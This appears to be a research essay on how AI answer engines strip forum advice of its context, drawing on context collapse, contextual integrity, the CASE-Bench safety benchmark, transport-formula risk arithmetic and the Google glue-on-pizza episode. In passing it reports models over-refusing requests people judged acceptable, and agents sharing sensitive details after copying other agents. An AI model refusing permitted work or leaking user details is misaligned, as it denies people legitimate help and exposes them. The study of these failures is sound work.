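Writing for an answer engine is much harder. The program may take one sentence of a post, combine it with sentences by other people, and present the result as its own answer. The writer doesn't know which question the sentence will answer or what will appear next to it. By 2026 plenty of forum members must know that AI systems use their posts, but knowing this does little to help them choose their words. Spammers who target AI search results, however, do write for AI systems.

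Retweets, in which one Twitter user reposts another's message, were a mild version of this. Marwick and boyd describe a norm of naming the original author, but people often altered the text, and the name was sometimes lost. Still, a retweet normally passed on one person's remark. Carmichael's white viewers also knew that they were listening to Carmichael, even if they may have disliked what they heard. An AI answer can merge remarks from an expert, a beginner and a joker and present them all in the same tone, as if one person had written them.

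Context collapse can involve more than audiences. *Why Don't We Post (Like We Used To)?* (Sarmiento, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to time (old posts stay in view beside new ones), to meaning (others reuse content in ways its author did not foresee) and to the conflicting purposes of a platform. The study, done for a project by the research firm Stripe Partners and Meta, used diaries, group interviews and observation with 127 teenagers in South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. Time matters a great deal for advice, because a reply that was correct for the products of 2014 may sit in the same paragraph of an answer as one from last month, and without dates the reader can't tell them apart.

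Many of these teenagers had responded by not posting publicly at all. "If you publish something, it's totally open, anyone can see it," said a Spanish participant whom the researchers call Isabella. These teenagers were worried about their image, so we can't assume that forum experts such as plumbers would react the same way. If they did, answer engines would gradually lose the people whose knowledge they depend on.

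### Nissenbaum's five terms

Context collapse describes a speaker's predicament when audiences merge, but not whether anyone did wrong by merging them. Contextual integrity offers a way to judge that, at least for personal information.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) starts from surveillance in public places. Most theories of privacy cannot easily explain why a system that records everyone in the street is objectionable when anyone there can already see them. Nissenbaum answered that each area of life has its own norms about which information is appropriate and where it may go. She built on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of society have different standards of justice. Her book on the theory, *Privacy in Context* (2010), argues that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately.

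*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) restates the theory and describes every flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), information type, and transmission principle (the condition under which the information is passed on). When a patient tells a doctor about her symptoms in confidence, she is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, symptoms are the information type, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. Other transmission principles include consent, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity. The theory identifies people by their roles, so it matters that the recipient is a doctor and not, say, the patient's employer.

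The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, but it can settle a case. Defenders of street cameras point out that passers-by could always see you. Nissenbaum replies that you could see them too, and a camera takes this reciprocity away. A similar comparison shows why putting a court's paper records online may matter, even if they were always public.

To judge a new practice, an evaluator compares the new flow with the established one on all five terms. If the new flow breaks an existing norm, it is presumed to be a violation, but it can still be justified. The evaluator asks whose interests it serves or harms, how it affects ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of healthcare.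 The same purpose can justify giving a patient's information to public health officials against the patient's wishes, if this helps to stop a disease from spreading.

### A cactus in five terms

In January, a member of a hypothetical forum for desert cactus growers posts a photograph of a wrinkled plant and asks what is wrong. Another replies: "Mine wrinkles every winter too. No water till March. I'm away all February anyway and it's always been fine." This is sensible advice, since desert cacti rest in winter and usually do best if they stay dry then.

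An answer engine retrieves the reply and gives someone else this advice: "If your cactus looks wrinkled in winter, don't water it until March." That person owns a Christmas cactus, which comes from the forests of Brazil, flowers in winter and needs water while flowering.

| Term | Reply on the forum | AI answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A fellow grower, whose other posts anyone can look up | A company's answer engine | From a person with a role in the community to a product without one |
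| Recipient | The member with the photograph, and other growers of desert cacti | Anyone who asks about a wrinkled cactus | From known plants to any plant |
| Subject | The writer, who is away every February | Nobody | Lost |
| Information type | One person's experience with one plant | A general instruction | From a story to a rule |
| Transmission principle | Offered in public, where other growers can object | Given in private, on request | Nobody who knows better is watching |

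The table usefully includes losses that are easy to miss from the wording alone, such as the disappearance of the other growers. The transmission principle has changed much as it did with the street camera. On the forum, the writer could see the plant and its owner's questions, but can't see the person who gets the AI answer.

Nissenbaum mentions a proposal by her collaborator Anupam Datta to add a sixth term, how the information is used. She is increasingly persuaded by it because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it. The reason is even stronger for advice, since someone might read about another person's cactus out of curiosity, and no harm will come of it until somebody acts on it. In the heroin answer, too, the use of a personal story had changed.

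### A privacy theory and a dead plant

However, the theory is founded on the claim that privacy is the appropriate flow of *personal* information, and its five terms describe the flow of information about a person. The AI answer about the cactus is not about a person, so the theory does not cover the harm to the plant. A tip posted on a public forum for anybody to use can be repeated anywhere without breaking a privacy norm and still endanger its reader.

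The cactus example also shows that privacy and safety can conflict. Dropping the February holiday from the answer protected the writer, because a burglar could have used that detail. But the holiday also showed readers that the advice was based on one neglected plant. Quoting the whole reply with its author's username would have been better for the reader but worse for the writer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, describes a related conflict. Investigators need detailed records to trace an AI agent's mistake, but those records can expose the people who used the agent.

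One reply to the objection is that much forum advice does contain personal information, such as the stories that breast cancer patients tell each other. Contextual integrity applies directly to these stories. A woman who describes her operation to others facing the same choice may well object if a company's product repeats her account to the world. But the theory then protects her, not a reader with a different illness who copies her decision.

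A defender of the theory could also try to extend it to safety by appealing to the purpose of the setting. A cactus forum exists to keep cacti alive, so an answer that kills them defeats its purpose, just as a leak of medical records defeats the purpose of healthcare. I find this the most promising way to extend the theory, but it is a stretch, because the harm in Nissenbaum's healthcare example comes from patients fearing for their privacy, and the cactus case involves no such fear.

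The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill proposed in 2022 using contextual integrity (CI) as a general tool for evaluating technological change. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, replied that it might be a useful addition to the toolkit but might not uncover every morally important impact. He also doubted whether its preference for existing norms suits technologies that raise new kinds of moral problem. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, opposes that use of the theory outright.

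Contextual integrity's preference for existing norms fits forums awkwardly. Nissenbaum defends the preference because an established norm probably reflects a settled balance of interests, though she concedes that it may only reflect what powerful people want. A norm can be well established on a forum and still do little for safety, as the uncorrected misinformation in the Italian mental health groups shows. Anyone who uses the theory to favour such a group's habits over those of an answer engine needs a separate reason to think the group's habits are safer.

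Critics also doubt that the theory gives definite verdicts. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis argues that if judges applied it in court, the better-funded side would tend to win, because the theory is complex and leaves much to judgement. A company whose data practice breaks a norm could still argue that the practice serves the purposes of the setting. Diamantis is writing about privacy cases, but a company that runs an answer engine could similarly argue, perhaps correctly, that its cactus tip helps thousands of people with desert cacti. The theory requires weighing that benefit against the harm to owners of other plants, but it doesn't specify how much each should count.

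### CASE-Bench: using the terms to judge safety

Contextual integrity can supply the vocabulary for a safety test, whatever its limits as a theory. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) observed that most safety tests for language models measure only whether the model refuses a suspicious request and leave out the request's context. In a summary for lay readers, they explain that this context includes who is asking and why. A question about poisons, for example, is more worrying from an angry spouse than from a toxicologist.

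Sun and colleagues took 450 harmful-looking requests from an existing collection, SORRY-Bench. They wrote two contexts for each request, one meant to make an answer safe and one meant to make it unsafe, and structured each context using the terms of contextual integrity. About 21 people judged each of the 900 resulting combinations, and the majority decided the label. Many earlier tests had relied on a handful of judges, but Sun and colleagues calculated beforehand how many they needed to detect a real difference. Models then judged the same combinations in three ways, with a plain verdict, with a score from 1 to 10, and with the probabilities they assigned to each verdict.

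Context had a large effect on people's judgements, and the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below 0.0001. It would have been strange to find none, because the researchers had written the contexts to pull people in opposite directions. The comparison between people and models is more informative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page gives the share of judgements in which each model agreed with the human majority:

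| Model | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (based on Llama 3 70B) | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

A model that ignored the context and always answered "unsafe" would have scored around 50%, if the human judges mostly saw the contexts as the researchers intended. All seven models clearly used the context to some extent. The models are now very old, so we can infer little about current products from the percentages.

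The result supports the idea that a description of who is asking, and under what conditions, changes what counts as a safe answer. But the test differs from the problem of forum advice in three ways. Its requests look harmful from the start, while a question about a wrinkled cactus would not raise suspicion. Its contexts describe the person who receives the answer, not the community that the answer came from. The researchers also stated the context explicitly, which people who type a question into a search box rarely do.

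Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between commercial models and human judgments in safe contexts, because the models refused requests that people considered acceptable. An answer engine that repeats advice without its original context makes the opposite error, because it is not cautious enough. A company could reduce one of these errors without affecting the other.

The benchmark makes an exception for requests in the category of child-related crimes, which always count as unsafe, whatever the context, according to its code page, maintained by the account BriansIDP. Some forum advice, such as the kratom post, belongs in a similar class, though for less terrible reasons.

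### Whether language-model research uses the theory properly

CASE-Bench belongs to a body of research that applies contextual integrity to language models, most of it about disclosure. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists benchmarks that test whether a model reveals what someone told it in conversation, whether it can apply US medical privacy law, and whether its verdicts match those of real courts. In one test of agents that work with a company's documents, larger models and more reasoning did not solve the disclosure problem. These disclosure studies don't check whether advice suits the person who receives it.

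Even as privacy research, much of this work has met with objections. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine studies against four principles from Nissenbaum's 2019 restatement:

| Principle | Studies that follow it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow, and not secrecy or minimal sharing | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform to the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 |
| All five terms are needed to describe a flow | 7 of 9 |
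| Norms themselves need ethical evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Researchers adopted the five terms but mostly ignored the rest of the theory, using laws or surveys as substitutes for norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Surveys record individual preferences, which can differ from what a norm requires. For example, patients may dislike doctors reporting certain diseases to the authorities, but the practice protects everyone else.

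CASE-Bench was not among the nine, but it also relies on a vote. I think the objection is even stronger for safety. Norms are made of shared expectations, so what people accept has at least some bearing on whether a flow of information is appropriate, but it has no bearing on whether a Christmas cactus needs water. The AI answer will kill the plant even if 21 people who know nothing about plants agree that it is safe.

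Another criticism is that none of the nine studies controlled for how the questions were phrased or how the options were ordered. Language models can change their verdict on the same flow when either changes, so a model that seems to understand a norm may only be responding to the wording.

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, repeat the charge that research on language models "washes" contextual integrity by borrowing its terms and neglecting its principles. They reviewed 31 papers and 11 tools that try to protect what users reveal in their questions. More than three quarters of the papers, and all of the tools, aimed at general use instead of a particular application. They argue that no single system of protection can suit every setting, and recommend separate products for separate purposes. This reasoning applies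 fairly well to advice. A cactus forum has one subject and a fairly stable set of expectations. An answer engine gets questions about cacti, chest pain and tax through the same box, so it has no single set of norms to follow.

*Got a Secret?* (2026) adds that most tests reduce context to a description of the task, such as writing an email to one's boss. In its experiments, AI agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. Forum members plainly also learn from each other what is acceptable, and a one-line label such as "from a steroid forum" would give a model very little information about those norms.

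Despite these criticisms, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework can be useful for other purposes, as long as researchers don't present the result as contextual integrity. Under that condition, the five-part description is a reasonable tool for tracking what happens to advice. It can't establish whether the advice is safe, because that takes knowledge of the subject, such as cacti or medicine.

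### What each theory explains that the other does not

Two cases show how the theories differ. In the first, a newcomer to the cactus forum owns a Christmas cactus and reads "Not a drop till March" in its original thread. The sender is still a fellow grower, the thread still mentions the holiday, and other members can still object. Contextual integrity finds nothing wrong, because the reply reached the forum readers it was meant for. The plant still dies if nobody notices the mistake. Marwick and boyd's concept of the imagined audience explains why. The writer was picturing people with desert cacti and left out what those people already knew. Contextual integrity misses this omission because unstated knowledge is not one of its five terms.

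The other case is the doctors' forum where Reddit displayed its "Related Answers". The page was seen by the forum's usual readers, so there was no new audience. Context collapse can describe what happened to the people who wrote the kratom and heroin posts, whose words were suddenly put in front of a medical forum. It is less useful for explaining the health worker's main worry, which was that readers would take the answers for the view of the forum's doctors. Contextual integrity accounts for this directly, as a change of sender. It also suggests making clear who is speaking, a remedy that doesn't involve the audience.

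Context collapse is therefore about a writer who can't know enough about the readers, while contextual integrity is about the company that moves the writer's words. The harm the AI answer does depends partly on how many of the people who receive it own a Christmas cactus. Neither theory accounts for that number, so neither can be used to work out how much harm the answer does.

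## Calculating the risk of the same advice for a new audience

Medical researchers who have tested a treatment in one city can estimate its effect in another using a weighted average called the transport formula. The formula accounts for differences in the mix of people between the two cities.

### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers, in their example, are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, nobody has to repeat the trial. The researchers can multiply the result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products:

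$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

For advice, the symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | Following the advice |
| $do(x)$ | Everyone follows it, as if an experimenter had assigned it, so that who chooses to follow it makes no difference |
| $y$ | Harm |
| $z$ | A type of reader, such as novices |
| $P$ | A probability in the original audience |
| $P^*$ | A probability in the new audience |
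| $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ | The harm rate for readers of type $z$ |
| $P^*(z)$ | The share of the new audience that is of type $z$ |
| $\sum_z$ | Add up the results for all types |

The new harm rate is the average of the harm rates for each type of reader, weighted by that type's share of the new audience. Pearl and Bareinboim were writing about experiments, and applying their formula to forum advice is this report's own illustration.

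Demographers have long used this arithmetic, which they call standardization. Pearl and Bareinboim added rules for deciding when it gives the right answer.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives an example of a treatment that harms women as much as it helps men. Its average effect is zero in a population that is half women, and harmful in one with more women. Similarly, a tip's harm rate depends on the mix of people who read it.

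### A tip about sharpening knives

Suppose a member of a cooking forum posts a tip about sharpening kitchen knives on a stone, and an answer engine later gives the same tip to the public. Of those who follow it, 0.1% of experienced readers and 5% of novices cut themselves. The numbers are invented, and "audience" means the people who follow the tip.

| | Forum | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced readers | 95% | 10% |
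| Novices | 5% | 90% |
| Cuts among experienced readers | 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% | 0.10 × 0.1% = 0.01% |
| Cuts among novices | 0.05 × 5% = 0.25% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% |
| Overall harm rate | 0.345% | 4.51% |

The tip is about 13 times as dangerous for the public as for the forum, although the wording is identical and each type of reader runs the same risk in both groups. Even on the forum, novices suffer 72% of the cuts.

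If replies on the forum also prevent 70% of novices' cuts, the novices' rate drops from 5% to 1.5% and the forum's overall rate to 0.17%. The public gets no replies, so its rate stays at 4.51%, now about 27 times the forum's. The 70% happens to match the share of errors that members corrected on the breast cancer list, but a correction doesn't always prevent an injury, because some people act before it arrives.

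### One screening question

The answer engine could first ask, "Have you sharpened a knife on a stone before?" and withhold the tip from anyone who says no. Suppose this stops 80% of the novices. In a stricter version, it also turns away 20% of the experienced readers, perhaps because they use a different kind of sharpener and answer no. Out of 100,000 people who ask for help:

| | No question | Question stops 80% of novices | It also stops 20% of experienced readers |
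|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced readers who get the tip | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Novices who get the tip | 90,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| People cut | 4,510 | 910 | 908 |
| Harm rate among all who asked | 4.51% | 0.91% | 0.908% |
| Harm rate among those who got the tip | 4.51% | 3.25% | 3.49% |

Asking the question prevents four fifths of the cuts. However, the 0.91% rate includes the people who were turned away, who are safe because they never got the tip. Among those who do get it, the rate is still 3.25%, and a novice who gets it despite the question runs the same 5% risk as before.

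Turning away 2,000 experienced readers prevents only two cuts, so nearly all of them lose a useful tip for nothing. Most of the 72,000 novices would also have been fine, but turning them away prevents one cut for every 20 people. A screening question makes most sense if a cut is between 20 and 1,000 times as bad as the tip is good. Below that range, even novices gain from the tip on average, and above it, even experienced readers would be better off without it.

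In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule allowing a similar arrangement for drugs. It lets companies sell some medicines without a prescription if buyers first meet an extra condition, such as completing a questionnaire. According to the FDA's consumer information, the agency has not yet approved any such medicine.

Some evidence suggests that such questionnaires can work. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) describes a study of 1,196 people who used a web application to find out whether they qualified for a nonprescription statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The result matched a clinician's assessment for more than 90% of them. That figure is an average over different types of people, so it doesn't show what share of unsuitable users the application would stop. Only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy, so the public may find such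 questions harder.

People also give false answers when the true one would shut them out. Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) reports that a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult age on it, because they had signed up with a false date of birth. Biometric Update gives Ofcom's figure for August 2024 as 22%. If a third of novices got past the knife question, the public's rate would be 1.51% instead of 0.91%. Unlike a child who gives a false age, a novice who once sharpened a knife badly may answer yes honestly.

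### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that each type of reader runs the same risk in both audiences. Suppose the original post said to put the stone on a damp cloth so it cannot slide, and the answer engine left this out. The public is then following a different tip, or what *Causal Inference* calls a different version of the treatment. If the omission doubles the risk for everyone, the public's rate is 9.02%, but someone using the forum's rates would still calculate 4.51%.

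Replies cause a similar error. The textbook calls it "interference" when treating one person affects what happens to others, for example if someone takes up exercise and persuades friends to join. On the forum, a member who gets cut and posts about it may protect the next reader. An analyst who looked only at the forum would see novices cut at a rate of 1.5% and predict a rate of 1.36% for the public. The true rate is more than three times as high, because the analyst mistook protection from the replies for safety of the tip itself.

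Often, nobody has measured the characteristic that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers know how well people speak a language but not how old they are. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill may differ in age and so respond differently. Adjusting for skill could then give the researchers the wrong result. If the two cities have the same mix of ages, no adjustment is needed. The researchers can't determine which situation they are in from the data on skill, so they need to know something about how people in each city learn languages.

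An answer engine could make this mistake by asking how long someone has owned kitchen knives. On the forum, people who have owned knives for ten years have usually sharpened them many times. Among the public, perhaps half of ten-year owners have never used a sharpening stone. The harm rate for these owners among the public would then be 2.55%, about 25 times the 0.1% that the forum's experience suggests.

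The original audience may also contain too few people of some type, or none. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, requires every relevant subgroup to have a chance of being in the original study. If nobody on the forum has arthritis, the harm rate for people with arthritis can't be estimated from the forum's records, and the formula can't be calculated without it.

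A forum can miss the risk to a small group even when some of its members belong to that group. Suppose 1,000 forum members follow the tip, of whom 50 are novices. With replies to protect them, there is a 47% chance that none of the 50 gets cut. The regulars could then tell other novices in good faith that no novice has ever been cut.

The original audience's data alone can't show whether the risks carry over to a new audience. *Causal Inference* calls this assumption unverifiable and says it relies heavily on knowledge of the subject. Most experts would expect cholesterol drugs to work as well in Canadians as in Europeans, but would not expect an extra $100 of household income to affect health equally in Niger and the Netherlands. For the knife tip, someone who teaches beginners is probably the right person to ask, since the forum's best sharpeners may have forgotten what beginners get wrong.

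### People who were harmed and did not report it

Even the estimated harm rate within the forum may be too low, because people who get hurt may not report it there. A novice who cuts a thumb might feel foolish, blame bad luck or never open the thread again.

De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, found signs of such a bias in Amazon reviews of a diet book. Among reviewers who reported on about six months of the diet, 64 of 69 (93%) said they had lost at least 10 kilograms. In a clinical trial that gave people the same book, only 19 of 71 (27%) lost that much. Fake reviews probably don't explain the gap, because the reviews were too positive in every period from 1996 to 2012. The comparison is imperfect because the trial's participants were all premenopausal women, while anyone could write a review. But a gap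 this large is hard to explain unless successful dieters were more likely to write reviews.

In another experiment, people were more inclined to choose a diet after seeing its typical reviews than after seeing reviews edited to match the trial results. Members of a forum can therefore keep recommending something useless or harmful even when they all report honestly.

These dieters were disappointed rather than injured, and the evidence on injuries comes mostly from medicine. *Assessment of Web-Based Consumer Reviews as a Resource for Drug Performance* suggests that people who review drugs online may downplay certain side effects, such as addictiveness. If so, posts that praise kratom or heroin may do the same. Doctors and other professionals also leave harm unreported, even though they have official systems for reporting it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by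 Hazell and Shakir, gathered studies that compared official reports with the number of reactions found by intensive data collection. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023), García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues still call under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems. I don't expect forum readers to do better, because most of them never post.

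The effect on the calculation depends on who stays silent. If half of all injured readers say nothing, whatever their experience, every rate looks half as high as it is, and the public's risk still comes out at 13 times the forum's. If instead every injured regular posts about it but only one injured novice in ten does, the novices' rate appears to be 0.5%, even without help from replies, and the formula predicts a rate of 0.46% for the public, about a tenth of the true figure. Members of the public who get the tip from an answer engine may not know which forum it came from, so forum members may never learn of those injuries and revise their opinion of the tip.

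### Risk per reader and total harm

Total harm is the risk per reader, calculated above, multiplied by the number of people who follow the advice. If 10,000 people follow the knife tip on the forum, without help from replies, about 35 get cut. If a million members of the public follow it, 45,100 get cut, or roughly 1,300 times as many. The larger audience accounts for a factor of 100 and the different mix of readers for a factor of 13. Even if the million were as experienced as the forum's members, 3,450 would get cut.

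Benefits also grow with the audience, so a large total amount of harm does not by itself mean that a company should withhold a tip. For example, the benefit of a million well-sharpened sets of knives might outweigh the harm of 3,450 cuts.

Good advice can change in both reach and audience after it becomes popular, as happened with the heart drug spironolactone. In 1999, a trial found that the drug helped people with severe heart failure. It can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels, but *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that severe cases occurred in only 2% of trial patients on the drug and 1% on placebo. The same article cites an American study in which prescriptions rose sevenfold after the trial was published. In that study, 31% of the patients would not have qualified for the trial, because blood tests showed poor kidney function or high potassium.

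*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), by Juurlink and colleagues, covers older patients in Ontario who had recently been in hospital for heart failure. Between 1994 and 2001, prescriptions for spironolactone (Aldactone) rose from 34 to 149 per 1,000 patients, and hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000. Both rose about four and a half times, roughly as expected if more people took the drug and the risk to each stayed the same. Deaths linked to high potassium rose faster, from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000, but from a very low base. In 2001, there were 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital than expected, while readmissions for heart failure and deaths from all causes did not fall significantly.

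The same trial had a different effect in Tayside, in Scotland. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) found that spironolactone use among comparable patients rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100 between early 1999 and late 2001. Hospital admissions for high potassium stayed at a handful, and the rate of dangerously high results in outpatient blood tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients. Doctors had also roughly doubled the number of potassium tests. Mild cases became more common, which suggests that the tests were catching the problem early. Wei and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between patients, so they can't prove that the extra testing was the reason. If it was, the tests protected these patients in the way that replies protect novices on the knife forum.

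## How answer engines select and summarise forum posts

In the knife example, the answer engine doubled everyone's risk by leaving out the damp cloth. Software can lose a detail like this at any step between the question and the answer, and most of these steps happen before a language model starts writing.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks an answer engine how to sharpen a kitchen knife on a stone, and a forum for owners of Japanese knives has this thread:

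| Part of the thread | Text |
|---|---|
| Forum and title | Japanese knives: "First time with a stone" |
| Opening post | "I've got it on a damp cloth so it can't slide. What now?" |
| Second post | "Fifteen degrees, light pressure, ten strokes a side." |
| Thirtieth post | "That's for hard steel. On a soft German knife an edge that thin folds over." |

The owner of a cheap German knife needs all four parts.

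The software first determines whether to write an answer. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, appear for only some searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 84.3% for those starting with "how", so people who want instructions are especially likely to see an overview. The software also searches for pages, often after rewording the question. This search can miss a whole thread, for example because the forum is open only to members.

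The software then ranks the pages and keeps a handful. The median overview in this audit cited eight. If the knife forum worked out a better method in a later thread, that thread may rank just below the cut-off. A reader can't always find it by scrolling down, either, because 29.8% of the sites the overviews cited were not on the first page of ordinary results.

Next, the software cuts the pages into passages. Companies rarely publish how they do this, but researchers have built imitations. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) reduced each web page to raw text, without its address, date or headings. They then divided the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which produced passages averaging 365 words. A short thread would fit into one window, but the second and thirtieth posts of a long thread would fall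 in different ones. Without the forum's name and the title, a reader couldn't tell from the second post that its writer meant a Japanese knife.

The software now chooses the passages that best match the question. Wan and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring window from each page. The second post should score well, because it describes what to do with a knife and a stone. The thirtieth post mentions neither sharpening nor a stone, and its first word refers to something 28 posts earlier. Many corrections are like this. The warning on the steroid forum, "It's his second course. Read the post", doesn't name a drug. A system that picks passages by their similarity to the question will therefore probably find advice more easily than the objections to it. This is an inference from how the method works, and the size of the effect on real threads is unknown.

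Then a language model writes the answer. It can merge the second post with a manufacturer's manual or drop a "usually" that limited a claim. But this is also the only step where the model may restore a lost detail, such as the damp cloth, from its training.

Finally, the system attaches links. Readers can find what the earlier steps removed if they open a link and read far enough into the thread. The link doesn't show which words came from which member, and a sentence built from three posts may link to only one of them.

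### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Digital Trends reported that people who searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza" were soon sharing an answer that suggested adding non-toxic glue to the sauce. Reporters traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. Morris (2024), in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, noted that the answer matched the comment almost word for word.

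The commenter was clearly joking, and the username, which appears in the headline of 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, was a further hint. Readers miss that hint when a passage appears without its author's name. The headline also implies that Google's deal to pay Reddit for its data was to blame. However, the comment was on a public page, so Google could have found it through ordinary search, and the reports don't establish which way Google got it.

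Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave the company's account about a week later in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that overviews generally don't make things up, because they show only information backed by top web results. She said they usually go wrong because the system misreads the query or a nuance of language, or because little good information is available.

Reid's example of the last problem was a different answer, which recommended eating rocks. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. Few pages discussed the question seriously, a situation known as a data void, and one page that mentioned it was satirical. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that the answer was real and that the idea came from The Onion. A geological software company had republished the article on its own website, so before any AI system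 found the joke, it had already lost much of its context, including the warning that The Onion's name gives readers.

Reid gave a different cause for the glue answer, saying it was one of several that used "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". Cheese sliding off a pizza is an ordinary kitchen problem that cookery sites discuss, although a Google spokesperson had described the viral examples in general as very uncommon queries. A shortage of serious pages therefore explains the rocks answer much better than the glue answer. The comment may have been selected simply because it answered the exact question in one sentence.

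Reid also said that a very large number of the screenshots in circulation were fakes. Some showed dangerous answers about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy, none of which Google had given. Such fakes make shared screenshots an unreliable basis for estimating error rates. Google reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. But those policies cover harmful, obscene or similar content, and an answer can be wrong without breaking them.

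In June, Google's AI again recommended adding glue to pizza. According to Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, The Verge had searched for how much glue to add to pizza and got the same advice, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the fiasco. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) also traced the new answer to news coverage of the old one. Fortune's reporters then tried various searches about pizza and glue and got no overview.

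The June question was also different, because it assumed that glue belongs on pizza. The first answer had left out the signs that the Reddit comment was a joke. The June answer drew on a news report but left out the report's point that the advice was a blunder, so deleting the Reddit comment in May would not have prevented it.

### Can a model tell that a post is a joke?

The early evidence was discouraging. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, took factual questions with known answers and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. They had language models rewrite the passages sarcastically, in some cases keeping the facts and in others changing them. Four models then answered the questions from ten passages at a time. The table shows how often they were right:

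| Model | Plain passages | All passages sarcastic but accurate | Mixed, with some passages sarcastic and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | 45.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large | 46.4% | 47.0% | 43.9% |

Sarcasm alone made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell by 2.5 to 5.9 percentage points when sarcastic falsehoods came before the correct passages. A person might have taken the tone as a clue that something was wrong, but the models evidently did not do so reliably. These comparisons include no plainly worded falsehoods, so they don't show whether the sarcasm reduced accuracy more than the false facts alone would have.

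The researchers then told the models to consider the tone of each passage and labelled the sarcastic ones. On the mixed passages, this raised the smaller Llama model's score from 41.4% to 48.2%. It barely helped the two Mistral models and lowered the larger Llama model's score.

In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained a model to rewrite sarcastic passages neutrally before another model answered from them. Accuracy rose by about 2.8 points when the sarcastic passages had their facts right, but hardly changed, on average, when the facts were false. That makes sense, because tone is the only warning in jokes like the pizza one, and a neutral rewrite leaves just a clear instruction to add glue.

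These models are all old, and the best current ones are much better at recognising satire. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) tested how well models could explain articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical news site. Another model graded the explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 4.94 and 5 out of 5 for describing the implied author and how the satire worked. Four small open models scored between 2.27 and 3.87 on the same two measures. Human graders agreed with each other only moderately on these measures, so small differences in score mean little, but this gap is large.

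A strong model that can explain satire on request would probably not recommend glue today. But the test is easier than an answer engine's task. The models tested had a whole article and a request that drew attention to the humour, while a model in an answer engine may get one comment among ten passages and a question about cheese. Smaller models also cost less to run, which gives companies a reason to use them for searches.

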